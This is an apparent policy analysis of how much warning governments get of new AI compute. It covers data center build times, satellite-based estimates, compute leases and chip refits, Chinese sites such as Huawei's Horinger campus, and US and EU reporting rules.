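Newer sites appear to have been built faster. Colossus 2, the largest site by compute from June 2026, took 16 months from land clearing. New Carlisle set the previous record after 25 months, and Fayetteville set an earlier, smaller one after 30. But this comparison has the same bias toward quick builds as SynMax's data, because it leaves out slower projects that are still unfinished. Hyperion, for example, has been in Epoch AI's data since December 2024 and isn't due to open until January 2028.

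Within a single site, size clearly matters. Suppose a campus has cost C₁ when it first operates at time t₁, and C₂ at a later time t₂. The extra time per tenfold increase is

$$b = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{\log_{10}(C_2/C_1)}$$

At Colossus 2, the cost of the capacity in operation grew from $9.1 billion to $35.8 billion in eight months, so b, the added time per tenfold increase in cost, is about 13 months. It is about 15 months at Abilene and 25 at New Carlisle. All three are at or above the year that Edelman and Ho expected. But a campus opens one building at a time, so more capacity always takes longer there, whatever the reason. Their claim is about separate projects of different sizes, where the choice of builder affects construction time more than size does.

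Edelman and Ho may still be right about what comes next, because Epoch AI's forecasts imply slower growth. The largest site in the forecasts is Fairwater Wisconsin, with 4.5 million H100-equivalents in May 2028. Reaching that from the record of 1.475 million in November 2026 means doubling about every 11 months. At the old pace, the record would be more than 8 million by May 2028. For IT power, the forecasts imply doubling about every 20 months instead of every ten.

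This apparent slowdown could easily disappear. Epoch AI lists a site only after construction has started, and only if it thinks the site has a good chance of being finished, so most of its forecasts cover only the next two or three years. The 2028 forecast therefore omits any site that breaks ground in 2027, even though a builder as fast as xAI could open it by the end of 2028. A government should treat the 2028 forecast as a minimum.

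### What the method misses

Permits are the best evidence of what a developer plans to build later, but they go out of date. Microsoft paused the second phase of its site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in January 2025. By May 2026 workers were grading the land for nine new buildings in place of the original design, so the old plans had both the layout and the date wrong. The regional grid operator had planned for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft demand in Mount Pleasant in 2026, but the one building that opened needs about 443 megawatts.

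Air quality permits list a site's backup generators, whose total capacity often matches the site's peak power. The largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that. Some local governments don't put their permits online.

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the fan-counting model doesn't work on them. New Carlisle, the largest site by IT power until late November, uses this design, so Epoch AI has to rely there on roofs, generators, filings and Amazon's statements. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which was consistent with Epoch AI's estimate for the first seven buildings. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. The Federation of American Scientists notes that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too, but the towers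 that release their heat are outside.

Satellite images don't show which chips a data center uses. If no company names the chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI decided that a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, probably belonged to Meta and changed the chips it expected there, though nothing had changed at the site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows the site's projected compute falling that day from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million.

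Heim and Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal too little about the number of chips, their type and their power use. A writer for the Federation of American Scientists who had worked on Epoch AI's project replied that images can still support broad estimates of capacity and an independent check on construction. The record supports both views, since Epoch AI's power estimates have mostly held up but its information about chips usually comes from sources other than the images.

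Revisions can also change Epoch AI's estimates for past dates. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Prometheus as the world's largest AI data center since late May, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's page for the site now gives 419,000 for that date, so Prometheus was never the largest.

Even completed capacity takes time to appear in Epoch AI's data. Oracle announced the six finished Abilene buildings on September 10, and Epoch AI entered the last two on October 28, nearly seven weeks later. On November 27 Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at its June figure of 946 megawatts of IT power, and three days later it listed 1,246 megawatts. The added 300 megawatts is more than the site's first cluster, and xAI could have switched it on at any time since the summer.

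## Gaining compute without building

Satellite images can show when a builder finishes a data center, but a developer can also gain compute from buildings that have stood for months. It can rent another company's site, put newer chips in its own halls, take back chips its customers were using, or run one training job across several sites. A government watching for construction could miss all of these.

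### The lease of Colossus 1

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the deal would give it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". Epoch AI estimates that the site holds 276,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that Anthropic started using it on June 1, which gives about 26 days of warning. The warning may have been shorter, because Anthropic doubled some customers' usage limits the day it announced the deal, crediting this deal and other recent ones.

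The change was not visible at the site. Epoch AI estimates that the site had reached its present capacity in November 2025, six months before the deal. The only addition Epoch AI noted between February and mid-June 2026 was some solar panels beside the building.

Other evidence hinted at the deal. SpaceX was training its next model at Colossus 2. According to an internal memo from the month before the deal, cited in a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald (2026), xAI was using only 11% of its chip capacity. Anthropic was plainly short of compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had grown in the first quarter at an annual rate of 80-fold, when the company had planned for tenfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). From this, an analyst could have guessed that one company had spare chips and another needed them, but a deal between these two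 was harder to guess because Musk had publicly attacked Anthropic.

Edelman and Ho's table lists a lead time of about zero only for companies that rent less than $30 million of compute. Colossus 1 cost about $12.9 billion to build, more than 400 times as much, and Anthropic got it in weeks. Their table may still describe the usual case, because a site that large rarely has so much unused capacity.

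Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.1 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chips, so the Colossus 1 lease increased it by a fifth to a quarter. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, the lease equaled less than two months of ordinary growth.

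Without the announcement, outsiders would probably have missed it. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) relies largely on power capacity and spending. For OpenAI, which has disclosed more than most, Epoch AI's 90% interval at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. The width of that interval is at least three times the compute of Colossus 1.

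The announcement was also incomplete. Two weeks later SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), showed that Anthropic was also renting part of Colossus 2, and that the rent was $1.25 billion a month in total. *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that by October the companies had enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found from both companies' filings that the monthly payment would reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December.

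Either company can use the contracts' 90-day exit clause once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so some of these chips could have another user by April 2027. SpaceX told staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can use its own exit clause from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

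Ninety days is more notice than there was of Anthropic's arrival, but the notice goes to the other company, not the public. SpaceX argued that it did not have to file the contracts, and none of its filings from its June prospectus to the end of October named Anthropic.

### A change of user at Abilene

In Abilene, Texas, the planned user of a data center site changed from OpenAI to Microsoft before much had been built. Epoch AI's records of the site, which is next to OpenAI's campus, begin in November 2025, when OpenAI still planned to expand there. OpenAI dropped the plan in March 2026. Its head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, wrote that it "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations" (The Republic). On March 27 the developer, Crusoe, announced that it would put up two buildings and a power plant there for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Crusoe had begun preparing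 the site and expected the first building to open in mid-2027, according to w.media's *Microsoft to add 900 MW to AI campus in Abilene, Texas* (2026).

Epoch AI expected the 900 megawatts to power 740,000 H100-equivalents in September 2027 and 1.5 million two months later. That is nearly as much as all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Even if Abilene's new buildings go to Microsoft, OpenAI could still end up running its models there. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Epoch AI lists both companies as users of Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia.

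The table again allows a government 12 months to decide and act.

| Change of user | First public sign | In use | Warning window (months) | Usable window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 to Anthropic | May 6, 2026 | June 1, 2026 | 0.9 | −11.1 |
| Anthropic's enlarged SpaceX deal | October 26, 2026 | December 2026 (expected) | At most 2.2 | At most −9.8 |
| Abilene expansion to Microsoft | March 27, 2026 | September 17, 2027 (forecast) | 17.7 | 5.7 |

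The change of user at Abilene came with far more warning because Microsoft still had to wait for the buildings. Such a change comes with little warning mainly when the computers are already running.

### Newer chips in an old hall

An owner can also remove old chips and install better ones. Power usually limits how many will fit. If the old chip provides c₀ H100-equivalents and needs p₀ watts, and the new one provides c₁ and needs p₁, a swap that keeps the hall's power constant multiplies its compute by

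$$\frac{c_1/p_1}{c_0/p_0}$$

In Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts and provides as much compute as 2.53 H100s, so replacing H100s with GB200s gives about 1.76 times the compute for the same power. At Colossus 1, which already has some newer chips, replacing the older ones would raise the total from 276,000 to about 410,000 H100-equivalents, a gain of nearly half.

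Later chips would give more compute for the same power. For OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, due in 2028, Epoch AI projects about 2.5 times as much compute per unit of facility power as at Abilene. Refitting Abilene with 2028 chips could give a similar gain.

Colossus 1 also shows what an upgrade can look like from outside. In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 newer chips to the 200,000 in the building, which raised its compute by 38% and its IT power by 22%. To handle the extra power and heat, xAI removed its air-cooled chillers, put up large cooling towers and connected a third substation over the following months, all visible in satellite images. Swapping chips at constant power might require none of these changes, and the utility would see the same load as before.

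The supply chain gives better evidence of a large refit. Buying tens of thousands of new chips takes about half a year, so Nvidia and the server makers would know about it months ahead. Used chips might also turn up for sale.

Money limits this route as much as power does. An owner who scraps working H100s gives up the income from renting them out, and the price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Replacing them makes most sense for a company that can get chips but not electricity, which describes much of the industry in 2026.

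### From customers to training

AI companies can move chips between training models and serving customers because both use the same kinds of chips. In their article on lead times, Edelman and Ho wrote that leading developers might keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their compute, even if slower construction held back the total.

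The arithmetic is simple. Training compute is the total multiplied by training's share. If the total grows by a factor g each year, the share has to grow by 5/g, and a starting share s reaches 100% after

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln(5/g)}$$

years. At the 2.2-fold yearly growth that Edelman and Ho used for OpenAI, a developer that gives 44% of its compute to training can keep up the fivefold pace for one year, and one that gives 19% can do it for two. The 2.2 comes from spending, though, and chips get cheaper, so the real limit is probably further off. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year.

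Anthropic would not gain much research compute by taking chips from customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 it spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and about $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), serving customers took less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. If the rest all went to research and development, cutting off every customer would have increased research and development compute by less than half.

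Developers have more room to enlarge a training run by shifting compute within the research budget, most of which goes to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Suppose Anthropic had put its whole stock at the end of 2025, say 1.2 million H100-equivalents, into a single run for 100 days. Under Edelman and Ho's rough assumptions of 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100 and 30% utilization, the run would have used about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. That is six times as many as Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed as the largest known run. At fivefold growth a year, a sixfold increase takes a little over a year, in line with Edelman and Ho's one to two years. Colossus 1 alone could have matched Grok 4's training compute in about 70 days.

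No company would go that far, since it would have to stop all its experiments and turn away every customer. Companies have mostly been under pressure to use more of their compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A developer that cuts off its customers also loses the revenue that pays for its chips. It may also be unable to redirect some of the compute that serves them. Roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran Claude on its partners' cloud services, and the partners may not let Anthropic use that compute for something else.

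Outsiders would see very little of such a shift. Tighter usage limits and slower service might be a sign, but limits can also tighten because demand surges, as Anthropic's did in the spring of 2026. Company accounts are more reliable but come out much later. The split for the first half of 2026 became public in late October, when a 100-day run that began in July would already have been over.

Anthropic said the chips it leased at Colossus 1 in Memphis would improve service for its subscribers. Even if it uses them only for that, moving customers' workloads there frees chips elsewhere for training.

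### One run across several sites

A developer with several data centers could train one model on all of them, but the usual training method makes this difficult. Each chip works on part of the data, then all the chips combine their results before the next step, so a slow link between data centers leaves every chip idle.

*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reports that SpaceX had trouble with delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two campuses more than 10 miles away. The site also had an aging network and a mix of chip generations. According to that account, these problems are why SpaceX had Colossus 1 to rent out.

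SpaceX's failure doesn't show that the method fails in general, since Google said in 2023 that it had trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers. Google also has the most to gain from the method. In June 2026, Epoch AI's data included 14 running Google sites with a total of about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000, so pooling all 14 would have given Google almost six times as much compute as Pryor alone. The four sites around Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, had about 510,000 combined and would be easier to connect because they are close together.

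Anthropic would gain less. The four sites that Epoch AI listed with Anthropic as the only user had about 1.35 million H100-equivalents in early June, twice as many as New Carlisle, the largest of them. But New Carlisle uses Amazon's chips and Colossus 1 uses Nvidia's, and splitting one training run between two companies' chips is harder than splitting it between two buildings.

An analyst could look for sites with the same chips and for new fiber lines between them, though ordinary cloud traffic needs fiber too. The clearest evidence is a developer's description of how it trained a model, which comes out after training is finished.

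### When the total is enough

There is a good case for not worrying much about compute gained without building. Colossus 1 held less than 2% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and the world total stayed the same when Anthropic moved in. Refits raise the total, but only as fast as factories deliver chips, and the total's growth had been visible for years.

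Redistribution also has a limit, though it is not yet close. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if they started at 20% and their compute grew a third faster than the world's, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

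The total is enough for some purposes. A government that wants to know how much electricity AI will need, how many inspectors to train, or when a law that applies to every developer should be ready doesn't need to know who rents which building. The total also limits how large any training run can be.

Construction lead times are a poor guide for rules that apply to individual companies, such as extra safety duties for any developer above a certain amount of compute, because a company can cross that threshold by signing a lease. A government that needed 12 months to respond would have been 11 months late for Anthropic's move into Colossus 1, even if it had forecast the world's total compute perfectly.

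A cautious government could plan around the largest running site instead of each developer's own, and assume that any well-funded developer could be using it within a month. In November 2026 that site was Colossus 2. On the same rough assumptions, its 1.475 million H100-equivalents could in 100 days do almost eight times as much computation as Grok 4's training used. Assuming such easy access will usually be too pessimistic, because few owners would let another developer use their best site. But a site that size takes more than a year to build, so the government would at least see a larger one being built before anyone signed a lease.

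## Undeclared data centers and sites in China

Leases and refits move compute between sites that outsiders already know about, but a government gets no warning of an unlisted site until someone finds it. Most unlisted data centers are unlisted because their owners have no reason to advertise them, but outsiders have difficulty telling these from sites that someone wants to keep secret.

### How much open monitoring covers

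In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By mid-September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44%. On December 3 Epoch AI estimated the database's coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

The last increase is small partly because the total keeps growing. At Epoch AI's central rate of 3.3-fold a year, the world's AI compute grew about 29% between those last two dates, so Epoch AI had to find about that much more just to cover the same share.

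The interval is wide because Epoch AI divides one estimate, the total compute at its listed sites, by another, a world total derived from chip sales. This comparison can show that about half of the world's AI compute is outside those sites, but not where it is located.

Much of the missing half probably consists of sites that Epoch AI hasn't tried to list. With some exceptions, it leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and it looks for the largest ones first. Sites under 100 megawatts get less press, and together they could hold a lot of compute. Coverage is also weaker in other countries, where permits are often unavailable, although Epoch AI accepts smaller foreign sites to balance its list. In late November, five US states accounted for 37 of the 99 sites on the list.

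Satellite imagery is a poor way to find data centers from scratch, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For example, a May 2024 image of the future site of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that indicated a data center. Analysts could interpret the image only after the developer, Khazna, announced the project five months later.

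### How Epoch AI measured Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has a data center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that was never secret. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony. Cottier and Bye (2026) used the campus as a case study in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* after a broad search of China's main data center hubs.

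The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, and the cooling equipment on their roofs is a better sign than their shape of which ones hold AI chips. An image from August 2026 shows one building in the North zone with three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and another with no visible cooling. Roofs in the South zone have many more cooling units. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and therefore need more cooling, so Cottier and Bye left out the North zone when they estimated capacity. Based on the cooling equipment, they estimated that the four finished buildings in the other two zones could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

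Images indicate that three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. One showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had colored "ghosts" around them, which appear because a satellite camera records different colors a moment apart and the blades move in between. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to start in December, because a local government announced in September that the building had passed its completion filing.

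Epoch AI lists 170 megawatts for the three running buildings and 216 megawatts once the fourth opens. The 216 figure is lower than 286 because Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the wider Horinger area. That rate may not hold for these buildings.

Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred the number from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, which puts the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

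When they wrote, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts. The ratio of the two sites' compute is the ratio of their power multiplied by the ratio of their compute per megawatt:

$$\frac{81{,}000}{1{,}112{,}000} = \frac{170}{946}\times\frac{476}{1{,}175} \approx 0.18 \times 0.41 \approx 0.07$$

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but an estimated 7% of its compute (interval 3% to 13%), because it uses weaker chips, which Cottier and Bye attribute to US export controls. An analyst who compared only the two sites' cooling equipment would have overestimated Horinger's compute by a factor of two and a half.

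Horinger's share soon fell from 7% to 5.5%, because Colossus 2's figure had risen to 1.475 million by late November while nothing had changed at Horinger. The fourth building would bring the share back to about 7%.

The longer-term forecast depends on which chips Huawei makes. Epoch AI expects one more building, with newer Ascend 950 chips, to open in February 2028. By its figures, the campus's power would grow by 62% but its compute by only 36%, because the new chips do less 8-bit computation per watt than the 910C. A government that assumed Chinese chips would improve as fast as the leading systems in the global record would overestimate compute.

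It is also unclear who uses the Horinger campus. Huawei's documents describe servers built for training and running large models, but Cottier and Bye think the campus serves many kinds of customers. One report mentions an eventual total of 50 buildings, which Epoch AI treats as unconfirmed.

Horinger accounts for 7.5% of the roughly 1.5 million 910C and 910B chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or exceed Horinger, one run by the data center company VNET in Ulanqab and the other by Huawei in Wuhu. If each of those held 160,000 chips, about what Epoch AI's estimate for Ulanqab implies, the three sites together would have less than a third of the total.

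### Zhangbei and the speed of Chinese construction

Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, has nearly the same power capacity as Horinger but far less compute. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts it at 169 megawatts and 32,000 H100-equivalents, assuming it uses Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to comply with US export rules. With the same chips as Horinger, the site would have about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

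Epoch AI has only two high-resolution images of Zhangbei. The later one, from December 2025, shows snow in the fan openings of some chillers. Warm air would have melted the snow, so those units were probably off. Epoch AI still counts the whole site as running from January 3, 2026, because the work looked nearly finished.

Neither Zhangbei nor Horinger was built unusually fast. Zhangbei's first buildings were running within about 16 months of the start of groundwork, the same as Abilene and New Carlisle. Horinger's first building took 20 months, compared with eight for Colossus 2. Horinger needed 34 months to reach 170 megawatts, while Colossus 2 reached 946 megawatts in less than half that time.

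One building at Horinger had a finished structure, apart from a few cooling towers, by February 2025, but Epoch AI did not judge it operational until May 2026. That is almost 15 months, about twice as long as the US buildings that Epoch AI has dated took to go from having a roof to operating. A shortage of chips, rather than slow construction, is a likely cause of the delay. In 2026 China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was running its most advanced stable production line at over 93% of capacity, and Chinese high-bandwidth memory was scarce.

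If so, visible construction in China currently gives long notice, but the notice could shrink quickly. A finished building waiting for chips can open within months if supply improves, for example because the US relaxes its export rules.

Official figures in People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) show that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). That is a little more than doubling each year, slower than Epoch AI's estimate for AI compute worldwide. The officials probably counted 16-bit operations, which would make the total equal to about 366,000 H100s. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 204,000 at Horinger and VNET's Ulanqab campus alone, though the check is weak. If they counted 8-bit operations, which H100s perform twice as fast, the total would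 be only about 183,000, fewer than Epoch AI estimates there.

A government watching from the first groundwork would have had about 20 months' warning at Horinger and 16 at Zhangbei. If it needed 12 months to act, that would have left about eight months at Horinger and four at Zhangbei. Someone relying on Epoch AI's database would have had no warning, because in November 2025 it covered only US sites, and both Chinese sites were already running by then.

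### Why small sites don't stand out

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, roughly the draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that 110 to 225 exceeded 100 megawatts. Both ranges are 70% intervals. Only a small fraction of these data centers hold large AI clusters.

Suppose one undeclared AI site exists, and investigators have a test that always detects it but also wrongly flags a fraction f of ordinary data centers. If there are N ordinary data centers of at least that size, the chance that a flagged site is the right one is

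$$P = \frac{1}{1 + fN}$$

The table uses an invented error rate of 5%. The last row uses the two sites with at least a gigawatt of IT power on Epoch AI's list in late November 2026.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Data centers at least this large | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 500 to 1,500 | Under 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 17 to 66 | 1.5 to 5.6% |
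| 100,000 | 100 MW | 110 to 225 | 6 to 11 | 8 to 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 GW | 2 | 0.1 | 91% |

Investigators could visit a dozen suspicious 100-megawatt sites, but they would struggle to visit hundreds or thousands of small ones. They hardly need a test for gigawatt sites, because they can examine each one.

The real numbers are probably worse for the smaller sizes, because Pilz and Heim thought they had missed many data centers in China and they wrote before most of the AI building boom. They estimated that the whole industry drew about 45 gigawatts. By SynMax's count, the US alone added about 11 gigawatts of capacity in 2025.

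Weaker chips partly offset this in China because they need more power for the same compute. Running 10,000 H100-equivalents takes 8.5 megawatts of IT power at Colossus 2's efficiency, 21 at Horinger's and 53 at Zhangbei's. A Chinese site is therefore easier to find than an American one with the same compute, as long as China depends on these chips.

### What the verification papers expect to find

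Researchers who study how countries could check each other's compliance with AI agreements disagree about how useful satellite images are. *How to Catch a GPU* is the most optimistic, putting the smallest reliably detectable site at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs an array of cooling towers. That combination is unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have any cooling tower.

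A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning, so images don't help identify it.

The evidence for the 10,000 limit is thin. It comes from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smallest, at 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that the limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. The limit also assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, the paper doesn't rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it considers hiding a site near the upper end difficult.

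Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put less trust in satellite images. They describe six methods that could each verify compliance independently, and class satellite images and open-source information as "less robust" supplements. Part of the difference is that they want methods that work against a state determined to break the rules.

Power data also become less useful as sites shrink. At 1 megawatt, the load resembles that of a cold-storage warehouse or a large hospital. A foreign government would need the utility's cooperation to get the data. The data are most useful when combined with images, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power.

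Supplier records are more useful for counting chips than for locating them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million went to China, and the rest went to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Even a complete list of owners would not show which building each chip was in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still favors tracking chips over searching for buildings, partly because several sites of about 5,000 chips each might train a large model together. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory, so the size of the site would not matter.

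The papers disagree most about human sources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues include both among their six methods, along with national intelligence, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. By that reasoning, large sites should be easier to learn about, since they have more employees and suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* likewise expects human sources and documents to become scarcer as sites get smaller.

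### Whether a large secret build would be noticed

Secret nuclear sites offer a partial test. Around 2001, Syria began building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. US intelligence officials told reporters in April 2008 that they had seen the building in satellite images but had not known what it was for. They identified it as a reactor in 2007, after obtaining photographs taken inside. Israel bombed it that September, when the officials thought it was close to starting up.

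Outsiders noticed the reactor only after about six years of construction, within months of its completion. Images showed where the building was, and people explained what it was. A government that needed 12 months to act after outsiders noticed it would have been too late.

Al-Kibar is only a partial comparison for data centers. The reactor building was less than 50 meters on a side, about the footprint of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, so it is a poor guide to a gigawatt campus with many buildings and its own substation. Reactors are rare and an undeclared one breaks a treaty, but data centers are common and legal, so finding one doesn't show what it is used for. Inspectors who visited al-Kibar after the bombing found traces of uranium, and a training run leaves no similar trace. The known cases also exclude any sites that were never discovered.

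In the summer of 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that the AI developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt data center and switched on part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* notes that the source gave no location, cost or construction timeline. If the report is right, a gigawatt site was built without any usable public warning, though Chinese officials and foreign intelligence agencies may well have known about it.

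Chip supply makes it unlikely that the whole site was running. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, a gigawatt of IT power needs about 665,000 Huawei chips, or about 475,000 if the gigawatt includes cooling and other loads. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025, so filling the site would have taken between 58% and 82% of that total. Z.ai's supplier is not public, but Huawei is the most likely one, and an order that large would have caused a shortage that its other customers noticed.

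Other large Chinese sites became public early. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about a gigawatt in Ulanqab that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. Reports citing people familiar with the project had appeared by August 2026, more than a year before that. In the same city, the energy company Envision publicly announced a campus with a planned 2 gigawatts, which began operating on August 6, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026).

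Envision calls its campus the world's largest single AI computing facility, yet it was not among the five largest sites in Epoch AI's late November ranking, all of them American. Either only a small part of the campus's 2 gigawatts is running, or Epoch AI's search of China's main hubs missed or underestimated one of the country's biggest sites. The first explanation is more likely, given how few chips China can make. Because the campus's location is already known, satellite images of its cooling equipment could settle the question.

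## Whether governments can act in the time they get

Analysts have to search for foreign sites that their owners have not declared. But a government can order builders to declare sites inside its own borders, as the United States did for almost 15 months.

### The US rule on large clusters

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*). A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data center, had links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could together perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

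Reaching the threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 50,500 H100s at peak 8-bit speed, about half the number Colossus had when it opened. With Nvidia's later GB200s, it takes about 20,000 chips and 42 megawatts of IT power, so smaller sites can reach the threshold as chips improve.

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out a mandatory survey on day 88. The order could cover a cluster still under construction, but it didn't specify how early a company had to report one, so officials could mainly expect notice of existing capacity. BIS surveyed only companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop highly capable models, so a landlord building for one of them might not have received the survey.

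A September 2024 BIS proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to report every quarter on clusters they planned to acquire or develop in the next six months. A report due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The proposal also dropped the condition that the machines share a data center, so a cluster spread over several linked buildings could count.

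How much notice BIS got would have depended on whether a company had to report when it planned to start building a cluster or only when it expected to have a working one. At Colossus 2, land clearing began on February 28, 2025, and the first cluster started on October 19. If plans to build triggered the report and xAI had settled its plans in time, its report would have been due on January 15, nine months before the cluster started. If only a working cluster triggered it, the period covered by the April report would have ended four days before the start date, so BIS would have heard on July 15, three months ahead. Satellite images gave almost eight months of notice. Building is the more natural trigger because the proposal lists "developing" a cluster separately from "coming into possession" of one.

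Quarterly reports can also come too late to give warning of a quick lease. If Anthropic and SpaceX settled the lease of Colossus 1 after April 15, 2026, the next report would have been due about six weeks after Anthropic moved in.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers keep records of who uses how much compute. Providers already have billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware, which can help show whether a job is training a model or running one for users. The 2023 order directed Commerce to propose similar record-keeping for foreign customers, and the paper recommends extending it to domestic ones. Such records would have shown Anthropic starting to use Colossus 1 when it happened, but not beforehand.

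President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes. A later order, which the site CustomsMobile reproduces, directed officials to review everything done under the revoked one. BIS appears never to have issued a final rule.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that Trump signed in June, sets up voluntary testing of finished models but does not require clusters to be reported. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

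### Europe's duty follows the model

The EU AI Act requires notice about models instead of data centers. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

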